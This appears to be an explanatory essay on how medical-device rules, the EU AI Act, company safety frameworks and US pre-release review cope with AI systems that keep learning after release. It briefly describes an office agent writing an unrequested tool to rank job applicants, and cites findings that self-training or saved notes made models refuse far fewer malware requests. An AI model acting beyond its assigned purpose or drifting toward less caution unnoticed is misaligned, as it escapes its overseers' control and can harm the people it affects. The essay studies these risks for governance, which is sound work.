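Suppose the X-ray software retrains every month. Under its plan, a new version must catch at least 90% of misplaced tubes and wrongly flag no more than 10% of correctly placed ones. May's version catches 93% and wrongly flags 8%, so the manufacturer installs it. June's version catches 94% but wrongly flags 12%, so hospitals keep using May's. If the original applications covered this procedure, the manufacturer would not need to apply to the FDA again, and the updates would not be substantial modifications under the AI Act. Current EU device law could still require a new assessment, unless the EU adopts the change plans that the Commission has proposed.

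Suppose a company sells a general agent to 1,000 workplaces. In each one, the agent writes notes about how people work and creates tools for tasks that come up often.

| | X-ray software | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding misplaced feeding tubes | Whatever the workplace asks for |
| What changes | Weights, once a month | Notes and tools, at any time |
| How to judge a change | Compare with radiologists' readings | Often no agreed answer |
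| Versions per year | 12, shared by all hospitals | 365,000, if each agent changes daily |
| After a bad update | Hospitals keep the old version | The agent may use it before anyone notices |

The agent's provider can't describe these changes in advance because they depend on what each workplace does. The provider could declare that the agent will write "helpful notes and tools", but that description is too broad to set a testable level of performance. If regulators accepted it, the exception for planned changes would cover almost any change.

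Most of the agent's notes would not count as substantial modifications. A note that a client prefers morning calls doesn't affect compliance or change the agent's purpose. But suppose an agent that normally schedules meetings notices that a manager often asks about job applicants and writes a tool to rank them. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use under the AI Act. Under Article 25, a business that changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The Act leaves unclear who made the change if the agent wrote the tool without being asked. Someone would also have to notice the tool among thousands of harmless changes.

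The provider could make the agent fit the rules by limiting what it can learn. For example, it could allow notes about scheduling, ban new tools, and test every type of note before release. The agent would then be easier to assess but would learn much less on the job.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. The developer's duties continue throughout a model's life, even if it is fine-tuned after release. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the model helping people carry out serious cyberattacks.

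Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 agree to update their safety report on a model if they have reason to think their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. New tools or further training could give them such a reason. This commitment suits a changing system better than a single test before sale, but it depends on the company noticing the change.

Another company that modifies the model may take on duties of its own. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this generally happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Suppose the original model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, and a business fine-tunes it on one million tokens every night. For a model of fixed size, computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the business would reach the threshold after about 6.7 million nights,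 or 18,000 years. An agent that only writes notes would never reach it, because writing notes involves no training.

The threshold is a reasonable way to identify companies that have effectively built a new model, but a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, a little self-training or a set of saved notes made models refuse far fewer malware requests.

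### What triggers a company's own review

Leading AI companies also publish safety frameworks that specify when they will assess a model for dangerous abilities. The triggers below come from versions published in 2024 and 2025 and may have changed, since companies revise them often.

- OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered updates as well as new models. Its examples included a small update that unexpectedly made a model much more capable, and major new features or permission to fine-tune a model if these made earlier safety reports out of date.
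- Anthropic's policy required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, with a fourfold increase in "effective compute" as one measure. It also required one after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.
- Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework required another assessment if a later version of a model had meaningful new abilities or performed materially better.

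All three recognised that a model can become more dangerous after its first release. But their triggers mainly covered changes by the company and measurable gains in ability. An agent that learns in a customer's office may not produce a new version for the company to assess. It may also become less cautious without becoming much more capable.

### Access before release in the United States

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

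Access before release assumes that a model has a release date and will stay much the same afterwards. If an agent learns every day, the government's 30 days of access cover only the version that existed before the agent started work. The government could treat every daily update as a new release, but with a 30-day review, about 30 versions would always be waiting, and each would be a month old when it came into use. It could review only major updates, but someone would have to define "major", as the FDA and the EU have tried to do. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the framework addresses models that keep learning.

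The government can also make a company withdraw a model after release. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. But this does not show that the government would know when an agent had learned something dangerous.

### Improvements that come from outside the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that rules focused on the model miss a growing share of what makes AI systems capable. They identify three sources of "non-model gains":

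- **Inference**, or more computation while the model works on an answer. With one such method, a small model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini.
- **Systems**, such as tools and software built around a model. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and it found a security flaw that nobody had known about.
- **Assets**, such as classified data or special equipment that the developer did not have when testing the model.

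They treat continual learning as a possible future source because most language models' weights do not change after release. Agents that write their own notes and tools already come close to continual learning. Shao's coding agent, for example, produced its own systems gain when it solved more problems using strategies it had saved.

Goemans and colleagues want to keep rules for models but add others. Companies that build unusually capable systems on someone else's model would share responsibility for testing them. Regulators could examine how a company manages risk as a whole, instead of one model at a time. Other rules could limit what agents may access and give each agent an identity so that people can trace its actions. Nine of the paper's eleven authors list Google DeepMind as their affiliation, and some of these proposals would move responsibility from model developers to their customers.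 Still, a customer often knows more than the developer about what an agent has learned in the customer's workplace.

One objection is that the model still limits what a system can do. Many of the best-known examples, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so controlling those models may still be the most effective approach. Goemans and colleagues reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach dangerous levels of ability by adding software to them. The objection also applies less to losses of safety than to gains in ability, because an agent can become less cautious without a better model.

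Cost is a more serious objection. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that regulators would struggle to oversee so many different systems, that company-wide requirements can turn into box-ticking, and that licences may favour established firms. The law firm ArentFox Schiff similarly argues in *Beyond the Algorithm* that rules covering a product's whole life are already making it harder for new companies to enter the medical AI market.

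Monitoring can also invade people's privacy. To check what an agent has learned in a law firm or a hospital, someone may have to read notes about clients or patients. Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could use automated filters and inspect records only when there are strong signs of misuse, but they doubt that this would be legally and commercially viable at the required scale. The filters would also be designed to detect deliberate misuse rather than bad habits an agent had learned.

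Strict rules can also prevent learning that would make a system safer. Freyer and colleagues, who include an employee of the device manufacturer Philips, point out that a fixed medical model gradually becomes less accurate as patients, equipment and clinical practice change. A rule that makes updates too expensive can therefore leave patients with a worse device. They recommend that EU authorities specify what evidence and monitoring a change outside an agreed plan needs, and when such a change should trigger a new assessment.
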